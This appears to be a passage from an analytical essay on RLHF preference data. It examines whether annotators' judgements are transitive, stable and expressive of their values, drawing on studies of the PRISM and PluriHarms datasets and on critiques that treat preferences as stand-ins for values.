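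Pooling raters supplies the repetitions but changes what is tested. If hundreds of people each judge one pair, we can use the percentages to test whether some mixture of orders fits the population, but not whether any one person is transitive, as Birnbaum's example shows. Most populations will pass this test. In Cattelan's example, Viennese students compared six universities and were allowed to state no preference. Their percentages satisfy all 120 inequalities of the form P(x over z) ≤ P(x over y) + P(y over z) by a wide margin.

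That study is still closer to what a test needs than most AI feedback. Every student was supposed to judge all 15 pairs, which would give 20 complete triads per student. However, 91 students overlooked the comparison between Paris and Milan and lost four triads each. Nobody judged a pair twice, so we can't tell whether a cycle in a student's answers reflects their preferences or a slip.

A developer could collect suitable data fairly cheaply by having each rater compare three answers to a prompt, with a "no preference" option and each pair shown twice among unrelated comparisons. Each rater would then make six judgements per prompt instead of one. The developer could estimate an error rate from the repeated pairs, then check whether cycles and intransitive ties among the three answers are more common than that rate predicts.

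## Whether recorded comparisons express what people value

A rater whose choices pass every test of transitivity has ordered the outcomes, but not necessarily by her values. She may have answered without having a preference, or her preference may have come from the developer's instructions.

### Replies with no preference behind them

Survey researchers have long known that people give opinions they don't hold, and Ghafouri and colleagues apply this finding to RLHF. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave essentially random answers. They apparently had no stable attitude but replied anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. When later surveys added an "I don't know" option, the pattern of answers changed greatly.

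Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' replies into four kinds:

| Kind of reply | Where it comes from | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but has to answer | Her reply changes when the same item comes back | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | She forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Her reply changes with the wording | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
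| Measurement artefact | She misreads the task, hurries or misuses the scale | Her reply depends on the order of presentation, or an obvious failure gets a high score | Fix the form or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | She has a real attitude, though it may not be fully settled | Her reply survives repetition and rewording, predicts what she does, and fits her related attitudes | Use it for training |

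The tests don't cleanly separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences, since both can make a person's replies vary widely. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore look at the item's content. They call an unstable reply a non-attitude if they can't think of any reason to care about the item, and a constructed preference if there are several reasonable ways to judge it.

They accept that some constructed preferences are worth training on. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a random utility model can represent it. But the same kind of model also fits coin flips and choices that depend on irrelevant wording, so the developer can't tell from the fit that anything is wrong.

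Their formal version of the theory does not allow ties. For each item, a person has one of two preferences or no genuine preference. The reader from the first section, who has considered answers B and C and finds them equally good, would have to be classed as having no genuine preference. On a forced-choice form, she would pick at random and repeat her choice about half the time, which Ghafouri and colleagues treat as a likely sign of non-attitudes. Excluding her replies would discard good evidence that B and C deserve similar scores.

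### Repeated ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable scores in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored replies from language models. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were. The researchers used a text-similarity measure to find pairs of similar items scored by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

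| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Inconsistent share for the median annotator | 56% | 37% |

The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. An appendix that uses the same similarity threshold as the main results counts 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and 55% of them are inconsistent. That is close to the median annotator's 56% but far from the 20% in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

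In a wider pool of pairs, all 100 PluriHarms annotators and 1,388 of 1,396 PRISM annotators were inconsistent at least once, which isn't surprising with dozens of pairs per person. The share of pairs counted as inconsistent also depends on the threshold. Ghafouri and colleagues chose 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the shifts in people's scores. If the shifts follow a bell curve, about a third of them will exceed one standard deviation, however small that is. The size of the typical shift is therefore more informative than the share of pairs that exceed the threshold.

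These data can test whether a person's scores are stable but not whether their preferences are transitive, because scores can't form a cycle. The data also don't directly show whether the person's ranking is stable. If someone scores two answers 80 and 60 in one session, then 60 and 40 in the next, both scores count as inconsistent even though the ranking is the same.

The clearest cases are 44 in PRISM where a person scored exactly the same reply from the same model to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues classified them as follows:

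- 25 were non-attitudes. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.
- 14 were constructed preferences. A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person, who may have found it balanced one time and evasive the other.
- 4 were measurement artefacts. A model merely repeated the user's question, and one person scored this 47 and 1.
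- 1 was a genuine but unsettled preference, about an AI agreeing with a political statement.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. They see the link between content and classification as support for their scheme, but the support is weak because they used the content to decide the classification. The 44 cases also provide little evidence about the value judgements that worry them most, since only four had value-laden content. This is probably partly because a model is more likely to repeat a greeting word for word than an answer about politics.

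For PluriHarms, they examined three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent apart from wording. In 17% of cases, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. The averages show why this can matter for pooled data:

| Pair | Average harm scores for the two wordings | People whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48 and 49 | 22% |
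| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 80 and 65 | 24% |

For the app, people's shifts in opposite directions cancelled out, so averaging would remove most of the problem. More annotators wouldn't help with the reactor, because the wording shifted the group as a whole. But one wording mentions "ignoring alarms" and the other "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms". A single researcher decided that these requests were equivalent, and an annotator could reasonably disagree. Someone has to decide which differences matter before calling a person inconsistent, as with redescribed outcomes in the discussion of transitivity.

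### What filtering changed

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. They did not use the 15-point rule to measure consistency here. Instead, they sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each person and theme, they divided the variance of her scores within the theme by the variance expected from a random selection of her scores. A low ratio means that she gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme.

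Annotators with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the others. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency correlates with more permissive judgements and so is not just random noise. In a simulation with five annotators per prompt, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the low-ratio annotators voted and on 11 when only the high-ratio annotators did. The paper doesn't connect either count to the 18.6%.

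Careful judgement can also count as inconsistency under this measure. Suppose five prompts concern cruelty to a cat, ranging from a request for help in stopping it to a request for a graphic story. One annotator scores all five at 90. Another scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The second annotator's scores vary much more within the theme, but that may be because she noticed that the prompts differ. If the filter removes people like her, it keeps those who judge a prompt by its topic and replaces a detailed ranking with a five-way tie.

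The 18.6% figure shows that the verdicts depend heavily on whom the developer includes, but it doesn't show that the filtered verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering improves reward models.

### A consistent answer to a different question

No test of consistency can detect that a rater has interpreted the question in her own way. Suppose the form asks which answer is more helpful. One rater takes "helpful" to mean ready to use, so she prefers A, the polite draft. Another takes it to mean informative, so she prefers B, which tells the student what the email should contain. Each makes the same choice again a week later, when the developer rewords the instructions, and when the answers appear in the opposite order. Each may also have a complete and transitive ranking, and both express real preferences, but about different qualities of the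 answers.

Psychologists call this a failure of measurement invariance. How the developer should respond depends on why the raters disagree. If they want different things from a chatbot, the developer could personalise it. If they only disagree about what the word means, the developer should rewrite the question, for example by asking separately whether an answer is accurate, complete and clearly written.

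To find out which it is, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they read the criteria, or using differential item functioning analysis. This statistical method identifies questions that people from different groups answer differently even when they are alike on the quality the questions are supposed to measure.

### Preferences come from reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their values and other reasons, so alignment research shouldn't treat preferences as basic. Even a stable preference about the right question shows only that a person considers one option better, not why, and the reason matters when the options change.

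Suppose two raters both rank the student's answers A ≻ B ~ C ≻ D. One puts A first because it is courteous, and the other because it saves the student time. Now add E, a blunt one-line email that is ready to send. The first rater might put E near the bottom and the second near the top. A developer who has only their rankings of the first four answers can't predict this disagreement, because those rankings are identical.

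Raters may also apply standards that aren't their own. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that annotators usually judge responses against a given standard, such as how well they follow instructions or whether they are harmless. They call these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements. A vegetarian can judge which of two steaks is better cooked without wanting either, and an annotator can likewise apply a company's rules on harmful content while thinking them too strict.

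Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think RLHF mostly teaches a model the standards for its role, although developers describe it as learning people's preferences. They object more to this description than to the practice. In their view, an AI system should follow standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and the people it affects should negotiate and agree on these standards.

They also distinguish what a person reports from what is good for her and what she thinks is right overall. In their example, developers ask users whether they would enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted stories, and most say yes. These answers may be good evidence about enjoyment but are poor evidence about whether the model should write the stories, since the users might answer differently if they considered the law and the interests of writers.

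Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who argued that people adapt their preferences to what is available to them. Someone who has learned to expect little may rank her options consistently for years, yet her ranking may reflect her lack of opportunities more than her values.

### How often researchers make the substitution

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. It found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values and 9% based values on principles. It also found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and 91% didn't specify whose values they meant.

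The way the reviewers chose papers probably raised the first figure. They started from four influential papers, at least three of them about learning from human feedback, and considered only papers that cite these. The figure for definitions is less reliable. Pairs of reviewers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, but this was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For the question about preferences and principles, kappa was 0.47.

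Some researchers knowingly substitute recorded preferences for human values. In one of the four starting papers, OpenAI's researchers wrote that their method aligned GPT-3 mostly with their labelers' preferences and their own, not with human values more broadly.

### Richer models of value

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling how a person gets from values to a choice, in three stages:

1. Evaluate. A separate procedure for each value, such as honesty or helpfulness, scores or ranks the options.
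2. Commensurate. The person weighs these results against each other in light of the context. She gets an overall order where she can, but may leave some options unranked if she finds the values incommensurable.
3. Decide. She chooses on the basis of that order, even if it has gaps.

A rater might give honesty more weight than helpfulness when judging the student's email, but almost no weight if the student wanted a comic sketch about late homework. The model of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also has an order for each value and a way to combine them, but its weights don't change with the context and its weighted sum ranks every pair.

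The evaluation stage is also harder than it looks. To judge whether an answer is helpful, a person has to work out what the user is trying to do and whether the answer moves them towards it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a developer can reduce such a judgement to a list of observable features. They also think people's decisions may contain too little information to recover the judgement behind them. They therefore propose research into using what language models have learned about words such as "helpful" inside a more structured model of human reasoning, but this method is untested.

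The review of 94 papers draws on psychology and anthropology instead. In the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, people in all cultures share a fixed set of basic values and resolve conflicts between them by importance. This is still an ordering, but of values instead of outcomes. The reviewers favour anthropological accounts, in which the meaning and priority of a value depend on the situation and the culture. They don't explain how to turn such an account into training data.

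### What an order can still do

An order can summarize a person's conclusions well even if it leaves out her reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves list an all-things-considered judgement as one meaning of "preference". Suppose a rater weighs honesty, courtesy, the student's interests and the professor's, and concludes that B is better than A. Then B ≻ A records her conclusion correctly, wherever her reasons came from. An AI system choosing between A and B on her behalf needs no further information.

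This defence is sound only if the rater made an all-things-considered judgement and the system chooses among options she has judged. She hasn't made such a judgement if the form covered only politeness. To rank a new answer such as E, the system needs information about her reasons, which a reward model can infer only from the text of the answers she picked.

Rodemann and colleagues defend ordering axioms differently, by distinguishing empirical alignment, which aims to match observed human behaviour, from prescriptive alignment, which aims to satisfy axioms chosen in advance. Under the prescriptive approach, a cycle is a reason to correct the data rather than give up the order.

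They add that collecting more data doesn't remove most of the biases in observed choices. A million forced choices from unrepresentative raters, or from raters who favour whichever answer comes first, are as biased as a thousand. They also mention that in PRISM, the preferences people stated in a survey differed from those they showed in conversation with language models.

However, using transitivity to correct choices can add errors if some replies are not genuine preferences. Suppose a rater's true order is C ≻ A ≻ B. She correctly picks A over B, then hurries and picks B over C. The procedure that Rodemann and colleagues recommend infers A ≻ C without having her compare that pair. Her one careless reply has made two of the three comparisons wrong, yet the record looks consistent. It would therefore be safer to check that replies are stable before drawing inferences from them.

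Transitivity also doesn't distinguish a good order from a bad one, since A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D and its reverse are both transitive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the same criticism of expected utility theory, whose axioms restrict how preferences relate to each other but don't determine which preferences are acceptable.

A developer who wants more guidance can use a written list of substantive principles to guide the model's training, as in constitutional AI. But if people choose those principles, the problem of unstable replies comes back. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered, and that "AI should be honest" might get a different level of support from "AI should not deceive users".

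### What to ask raters

If Ghafouri and colleagues are right, developers should test whether annotators' answers are consistent before training on them. Their cheapest scheme repeats 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, 500 repeated judgements add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to identify only the least consistent annotators. With 20 repeats on a forced-choice form, someone who flips a coin for every answer has about a 6% chance of agreeing with herself at least 14 times, while someone who normally repeats 80% of her choices has about a 9% chance of agreeing with herself fewer than 14 times.

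A more expensive scheme also includes two equivalent wordings of 10–15% of the items, to find replies that depend on phrasing. Finding raters who read the criteria differently requires the interviews and group comparisons described above, and a full study of this kind roughly doubles the cost of annotation. Developers can't avoid the tests by screening people in advance, because demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the inconsistency ratio.

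If Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right, developers should ask raters different questions. At a minimum, a dataset should record which standard each rater applied. A developer could also ask several questions about each pair, such as which answer follows the instructions better, which one the rater would want herself, and which one an assistant should give considering everyone affected. If the replies mostly agree, one ranking may be enough. Otherwise, the developer has to decide which to train on. For judgements of harm, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving priority to the people most exposed to it, since a majority may not notice some forms of discrimination.

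If the order is defended as a summary of considered judgements, a single question can be enough, provided it asks for an overall judgement and gives the rater enough time and information to make one. To use transitivity as a norm that the rater herself accepts, the developer can show her any three choices that form a cycle and ask whether she wants to change one. A rater who made a slip will probably be glad to fix it, but one who prefers whichever answer wins on more criteria may stand by all three choices, and a developer who corrects them anyway is overruling her. The original choices should stay in the dataset, because tests of transitivity are meaningless on corrected data.
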